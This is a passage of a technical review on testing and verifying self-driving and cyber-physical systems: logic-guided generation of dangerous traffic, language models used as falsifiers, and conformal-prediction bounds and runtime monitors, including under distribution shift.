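### Generating dangerous traffic

The Toyota group's falsifiers searched over throttle signals and sensor errors. To test a self-driving car, engineers also have to search over what other road users do, and the resulting traffic has to be believable. *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues, 2026), which Deshmukh co-wrote, uses a diffusion model to generate this traffic. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into data, in this case six seconds of movement for every road user in a recorded scene.

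The engineer writes a formula for the danger, for example that at some moment a fast vehicle is within the safety distance of a moving cyclist or pedestrian. The program scores the generated scene against the formula, calculates how the score depends on the noise, and adjusts the noise to raise the score. A penalty keeps the noise within the range that the model normally receives, which helps keep the traffic plausible. If the score is still not positive at the step limit, the program starts again from new noise.

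The formulas come from a logic called STREL, which treats the scene as a network of road users, so one formula can cover any number of them. A condition such as "is a motorbike" is either true or false, with no margin for the optimiser to improve. The team's Colored STREL sorts road users by type first and then computes the score from speeds and distances.

They tried three formulas, each on one busy or varied scene, and generated 30 versions with and without guidance. They counted a potential collision whenever a vehicle came within 0.9 metres of another road user.

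| Situation in the formula | Potential collisions, unguided | Potential collisions, guided |
|---|---|---|
| Fast vehicle near a cyclist or pedestrian | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Fast vehicle behind a slow one | 5 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Fast car surrounded by slow cars | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The share of scenes that satisfied the formula rose from about 13.6% to 100%. The algorithm restarts until it succeeds, which makes the 100% less impressive. The collision counts are better evidence, though they come from only three scenes. The experiments also did not include any driving software. The model generates all the vehicles together, and Bonin and colleagues leave attacks on a particular driving policy to future work.

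*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), by another group, does include the software under test. A language model drafts the formula from a description, and a type checker accepts or rejects it. Independent judges found 203 of the 204 scenarios that passed the system's monitor to be valid. The scenarios made learned planners fail when failure was avoidable, and further training on them lowered one planner's failure rate.

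Language models can also run the search itself. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaced the numerical optimiser with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The prompt contains the STL formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten latest attempts, with their scores and the moment that determined each score. The rest of the falsification loop is standard, with a limit of 100 simulations.

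This method ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 specifications from the ARCH-COMP falsification benchmarks. On six of them, it found a violation in its first simulation in all ten runs. One of the six requires a car's speed to stay below 120 for 20 seconds. A model given the words "throttle" and "speed" can guess full throttle, while a numerical optimiser starts with ten unlabelled numbers. FReaK, the best earlier tool, needed 4.8 simulations on average, and random sampling never succeeded. The benchmarks are public, so they may also have been in the model's training data.

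The language model loses its advantage when the names suggest no answer. It never falsified four of the specifications, two of them about gear changes. FReaK falsified all four in every run, in an average of 2 to 45 simulations depending on the specification, so the limit of 100 simulations does not explain the difference. On one neural-network controller, the language model succeeded in one run out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten. It makes sense for testers to run both kinds of tool.

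### When the specification is wrong

Neither better search nor a proof can make up for a wrong or incomplete formula. The reward-shaping theorem guarantees the best chance of satisfying the automaton, even if whoever wrote the automaton forgot to forbid crossing a busy road between A and B. Bonin and colleagues concede that writing complete and correct STL specifications for many interacting agents is an "inherently hard and error-prone task".

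One reply, from Hekmatnejad, Deshmukh and colleagues, is that having no specification is worse, because "without requirements, any system behavior is acceptable" and nobody can test it. They give the example of a carmaker and a supplier who have never settled whether a classifier must recognise everything within laser range or only objects above a certain size in pixels. A written formula may be wrong, but both companies can read it and argue about it, which is a good reason to write one.

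Deshmukh's other reply is to get specifications from data, as the Toyota group did when it mined requirements from simulations. *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* (Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh, 2021) lists mining specifications among the challenges for perception. Bonin and colleagues want to infer dangerous situations automatically from the road layout and the positions of the vehicles. Inference from data seems safer for test scenarios than for requirements, because a badly inferred scenario only wastes a test, while a mined requirement can reproduce the design's faults.

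Using language models to draft specifications raises the same problem. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still list specification engineering as an open research challenge. They want every generated specification checked for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, agreement with observed behaviour and traceability to the system's requirements. These checks would catch many bad drafts but would miss a hazard that is absent from the requirements and has not yet shown up in the system's behaviour.

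## Statistical guarantees in place of absolute ones, 2022 to 2026

Even when a specification is correct, exact verification may not be able to check whether the closed-loop system meets it. Deshmukh mentioned statistical guarantees as the alternative in his 2023 workshop talk. An engineer who accepts a small, stated chance of failure can learn something about the system just by running it many times.

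In the 2024 survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao, Deshmukh and colleagues advocate conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past samples to bound a new one, as a "lightweight alternative" to analysing a model of the system. A 2025 tutorial by Lindemann and Deshmukh with the same title covers much of the same ground. Lindemann and Deshmukh do not dismiss proof in either work, and in the survey they and their colleagues recommend combining offline verification, done before the system runs, with online verification, done while it runs. In the abstract of a May 2025 talk, Deshmukh describes using both statistical and formal verification algorithms. Nothing in these works shows that he prefers one to the other.

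### From a thousand runs to a bound

Suppose an engineer runs the closed loop K times under randomly drawn conditions and gives each run a score, where higher is worse. These runs are the calibration data. The engineer then draws and scores one more run in the same way. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the p lowest is p/(K + 1).

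Let δ be the failure probability that the engineer will accept. The smallest p for which p/(K + 1) is at least 1 − δ is

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The new score is among the p lowest exactly when it is no higher than the p-th smallest calibration score. Call that calibration score C. The new score then stays at or below C with probability at least 1 − δ.

To apply this to the specification "x stays below 3 from time 0 to 100", the engineer uses the negative of the robustness as the score, which equals the peak value of x, minus 3. With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so C is the 951st smallest score. If C is −0.1, a new run peaks at 2.9 or lower with probability at least 95%, so it satisfies the specification with at least that probability. If C is 0.2, the 95% bound on the peak is 3.2, which is too high to guarantee the specification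 at that level.

The statistical argument does not use the controller's neurons or the plant's equations. A controller with a billion weights therefore needs no more calibration runs than one with ten, and the main computation is a sort. This is a big advantage over exact verification.

The runs must be a random sample, however. A falsifier searches for bad runs, so its runs cannot serve as calibration data. For the same reason, the Toyota group could not assign a probability to a mined specification that had survived its searches.

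### The price of rare failures

The p-th smallest of K scores exists only if p is at most K, which requires

K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

For δ = 0.05 this is 19 runs, and C is the worst of the 19 scores. For a failure probability of one in a million it is 999,999 runs, and every run has to satisfy the specification. At 100 seconds per run, they would take just over three years on one machine. A large cluster can simulate them much faster, but the engineer then has to show that the simulator matches real driving. Each new version of the controller also needs its own calibration runs, because it may behave differently.

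### An average over calibration sets

The 95% in the example is a probability over the random draw of both the calibration runs and the new run. Suppose a car violates its specification in 10% of runs. It will still pass 19 random runs in a row about 14% of the time, and an engineer who draws such a set will conclude that the car fails at most 5% of the time. The theorem is still true, because it only guarantees that the bound holds 95% of the time on average over all possible calibration sets.

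More calibration runs make a misleading calibration set less likely. If the scores vary continuously, the share of new runs that a given bound covers follows a beta distribution. For δ = 0.05, the standard deviation of that share is about 2.1 percentage points with 100 calibration runs and 0.7 with 1,000.

An engineer can also ask for a guarantee about the one calibration set actually drawn. Lindemann and colleagues describe a calibration-conditional version, which adds a second probability, β. With probability at least 1 − β, the calibration set gives a bound that covers at least 1 − δ of new runs. The simplest formula replaces 1 − δ with

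1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

For K = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this adds about 0.048, and C becomes the 999th smallest score instead of the 951st. A sharper formula for small δ gives the 982nd. If no run fails, an engineer needs 90 random runs, not 19, to be 99% sure that at most 5% of runs violate the specification.

A regulator certifying one car has only one calibration set, so the conditional version seems the right one to use. The survey uses the average version throughout, but its authors note that all their algorithms can be adapted to the conditional one.

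### Monitors that forecast

A controller that satisfies its specification in 99% of runs may still be violating it in the current run, and an onboard monitor should warn of this. Deshmukh and his co-authors rejected forecasts as untrustworthy in 2015, but conformal prediction can bound a forecast's error.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), again with Deshmukh as a co-author, developed two such monitors in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*. Both use an LSTM, a neural network, to forecast how a run will continue from what has happened so far. Some earlier work, including a 2022 paper by Deshmukh and others, trained the network for one specification. Here it forecasts the states themselves, so engineers can change the specification without retraining the network.

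The direct method bounds the error in the predicted robustness. Suppose that, 40 time units into a run, x has peaked at 2.6 and the network forecasts a later peak of 2.7, so the predicted robustness is 0.3. The engineer has made the same forecast on 1,000 calibration runs and recorded how much the predicted robustness exceeded the actual robustness in each. If the 951st smallest excess is 0.2, the final robustness is at least 0.1 with probability 95%. The 2015 monitor could only give the interval [−2, 0.4] at this point.

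The indirect method bounds the distance between the predicted and actual state at each future step. It then computes the worst robustness that any states within those distances of the predictions could produce. An engineer can see from this which part of the specification is at risk, and when. But the bounds must hold at all H steps together, so the method allows each step a failure probability of only δ/H.

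They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The specification required the altitude to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. With δ = 0.05, the indirect method allows each step a failure probability of 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The team had 5,680 runs, and with that number the formula selects the largest of the 5,680 errors at every step, which probably explains why the indirect method gave the more cautious estimates. In their tutorial, Lindemann and Deshmukh present a remedy from later work, which scores each run by its largest weighted error over the whole forecast so that δ need not be divided among the steps.

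The team also tested the direct method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on two neural-network controllers that keep a car in its lane through a long left turn. One had learned by imitation and the other used a barrier function learned from expert driving. There were only 200 calibration runs for each controller, too few for the indirect method. One specification limited the distance from the lane centre to 2.25 after the first ten seconds. The other required the car to recover within five seconds whenever that distance reached 1.25, and then to stay within 1.25 for another five. These are the direct method's results on 100 test runs each, with a target of 95% for the middle column:

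| System and specification | Forecast error within bound | No false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 100 |
| Imitation controller, lane limit | 95 | 99 |
| Barrier controller, lane limit | 95 | 100 |
| Imitation controller, recovery | 98 | 99 |
| Barrier controller, recovery | 92 | 98 |

The 92 is within the range expected by chance with 200 calibration runs and 100 tests. The last column is less informative than it looks because it also counts runs in which the monitor gave no assurance, so a monitor that never gave any would score 100.

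More seriously, the 95% applies to all runs together, not to runs that resemble the current one. Suppose the car skids in 4% of runs, and the forecast is far too optimistic in every skid. The monitor can be wrong about all of them and still meet its guarantee. The survey notes that a guarantee for each particular input is impossible without further assumptions. The guarantee also covers only one forecast at one fixed time. If the monitor repeats the check throughout a drive, the 95% applies to each check separately, and the guarantee for the whole drive is weaker.

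### Proof for the model, statistics for the gap

In his half of the tutorial, Deshmukh returns to the problem of the learned plant model. Conformal prediction can bound how far the model's behaviour strays from the machine's. He presents a method that he developed with Hashemi and Lindemann:

1. The engineer records trajectories of the real system from random starting states and trains a ReLU network to reproduce them.
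2. A reachability tool, NNV, encloses every trajectory that the network can produce from the whole set of starting states.
3. On separate calibration trajectories, the program finds the largest gap between the network's prediction and the real trajectory, over all state variables and time steps. It weights the gaps so that a variable with large units does not dominate.
4. The program enlarges the enclosure by the conformal bound on that gap. A new real trajectory then stays inside with probability at least 1 − δ.

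If the enlarged enclosure avoids the unsafe states, the real system does too, with the same probability. The experiments used a failure probability of 0.01 and 40,000 calibration trajectories.

The size of the enlargement depends on how the network was trained. Standard training minimises the average squared error, which can be low even when a few errors are large enough to determine the bound. The team therefore trained the network to reduce a high quantile of the error. Deshmukh lists systems with a thousand states, systems whose states can be known only through sensors, and resource-intensive sampling as open problems.

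For a single specification, the network and enclosure may not be worth the extra work. Sorting the robustness scores of real runs gives a guarantee directly, without either step making it looser. The enclosure is more useful when the unsafe set may change, since engineers can compare it with the new set without collecting more runs.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) assume that the plant's equations and the controller are known, and use conformal prediction only for the perception network's errors. They then use reachability analysis to determine how those errors can affect the closed loop.

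Loose error bounds make the reachable sets grow at every step, so the team looked for tighter ones. They observed that perception errors often depend more on the system's state than on time; a camera image, for example, may blur at high speed. Their program splits the state space into regions, gives each region its own bound, and uses a genetic algorithm to choose the regions. It also merges similar branches of the reachability analysis to speed up the computation. They tried this on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, with camera images as input, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with bounds that vary only with time.

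Geng and colleagues' approach looks better than Deshmukh's where good equations exist, because it doesn't use data to relearn known physics. Deshmukh's method is for systems without such equations. But Geng and colleagues' guarantee covers only the perception errors. If the tyres slip and the equations don't account for it, the real car can leave the computed set even if the perception bound holds.

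### When the road differs from the test

All these methods assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. On a slide titled "What's under the rug?", Deshmukh calls this a big assumption, since conditions often change between the laboratory and the real world. The ranking argument fails if the new run differs systematically from the others, so a bound of −0.1 on x − 3 calculated from a thousand dry-weather runs is not guaranteed to hold in rain.

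His reply is robust conformal prediction, a method by Cauchois and others that allows for a shift of limited size. One measure of the shift is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it is at most τ, the formula in the tutorial takes calibration score number

⌈(1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + τ)(K + 1)⌉.

With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, a shift of 0.02 means using the 972nd smallest score, and a shift of 0.04 means using the 992nd. At a shift of 0.05, the required rank exceeds 1,000, so there is no finite bound.

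More data does not remove that limit. If the distributions may differ by 5%, then 5% of the runs on the road could be of a kind absent from calibration, and all of them could fail. The allowed shift must therefore be smaller than the allowed failure probability. To guarantee at most one failure in a million runs, the engineer would have to show that the test and road distributions differ by less than one part in a million in total variation. That is much harder than collecting the 999,999 runs, and it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a car on public roads.

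The designer has to supply τ. Deshmukh calls this "a burden on the designer" but points out that designers in robust control already have to state how much noise they expect. He suggests estimating the shift by fitting probability densities to data from both settings and measuring the distance between them. The engineer can compare the distributions of the scores, which are single numbers, and this is easier than comparing distributions of whole trajectories. But the estimate requires runs from deployment, which the engineer may not have before launch. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

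The adjustment helps when the bound on the shift is right. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), Deshmukh, Zhao, Lindemann and two Toyota researchers added it to the predictive monitors. In their test, only the robust version reached the 80% target, because the ordinary bound was too small. That target is enough to test the theory but far below what a car needs. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to rules about space as well as time.

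*When Environments Shift* (2026) assumes that the shift depends on something the system can observe, such as traffic density, instead of using one worst-case number. A diffusion model learns how the behaviour of the surroundings changes with that quantity. During operation, the system measures the current density, generates synthetic calibration data to match it, and computes new conformal bounds for its planner. The planner remained safe under a variety of shifts in simulation.

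This is a more practical way to handle changes the designer has foreseen. Engineers can measure traffic density, but they can rarely measure the total variation between two sets of roads. The guarantee now depends on choosing the right quantity to measure and on the accuracy of the diffusion model. Measuring traffic density would not reveal black ice, and Geng and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative models are valid substitutes for the real environment.
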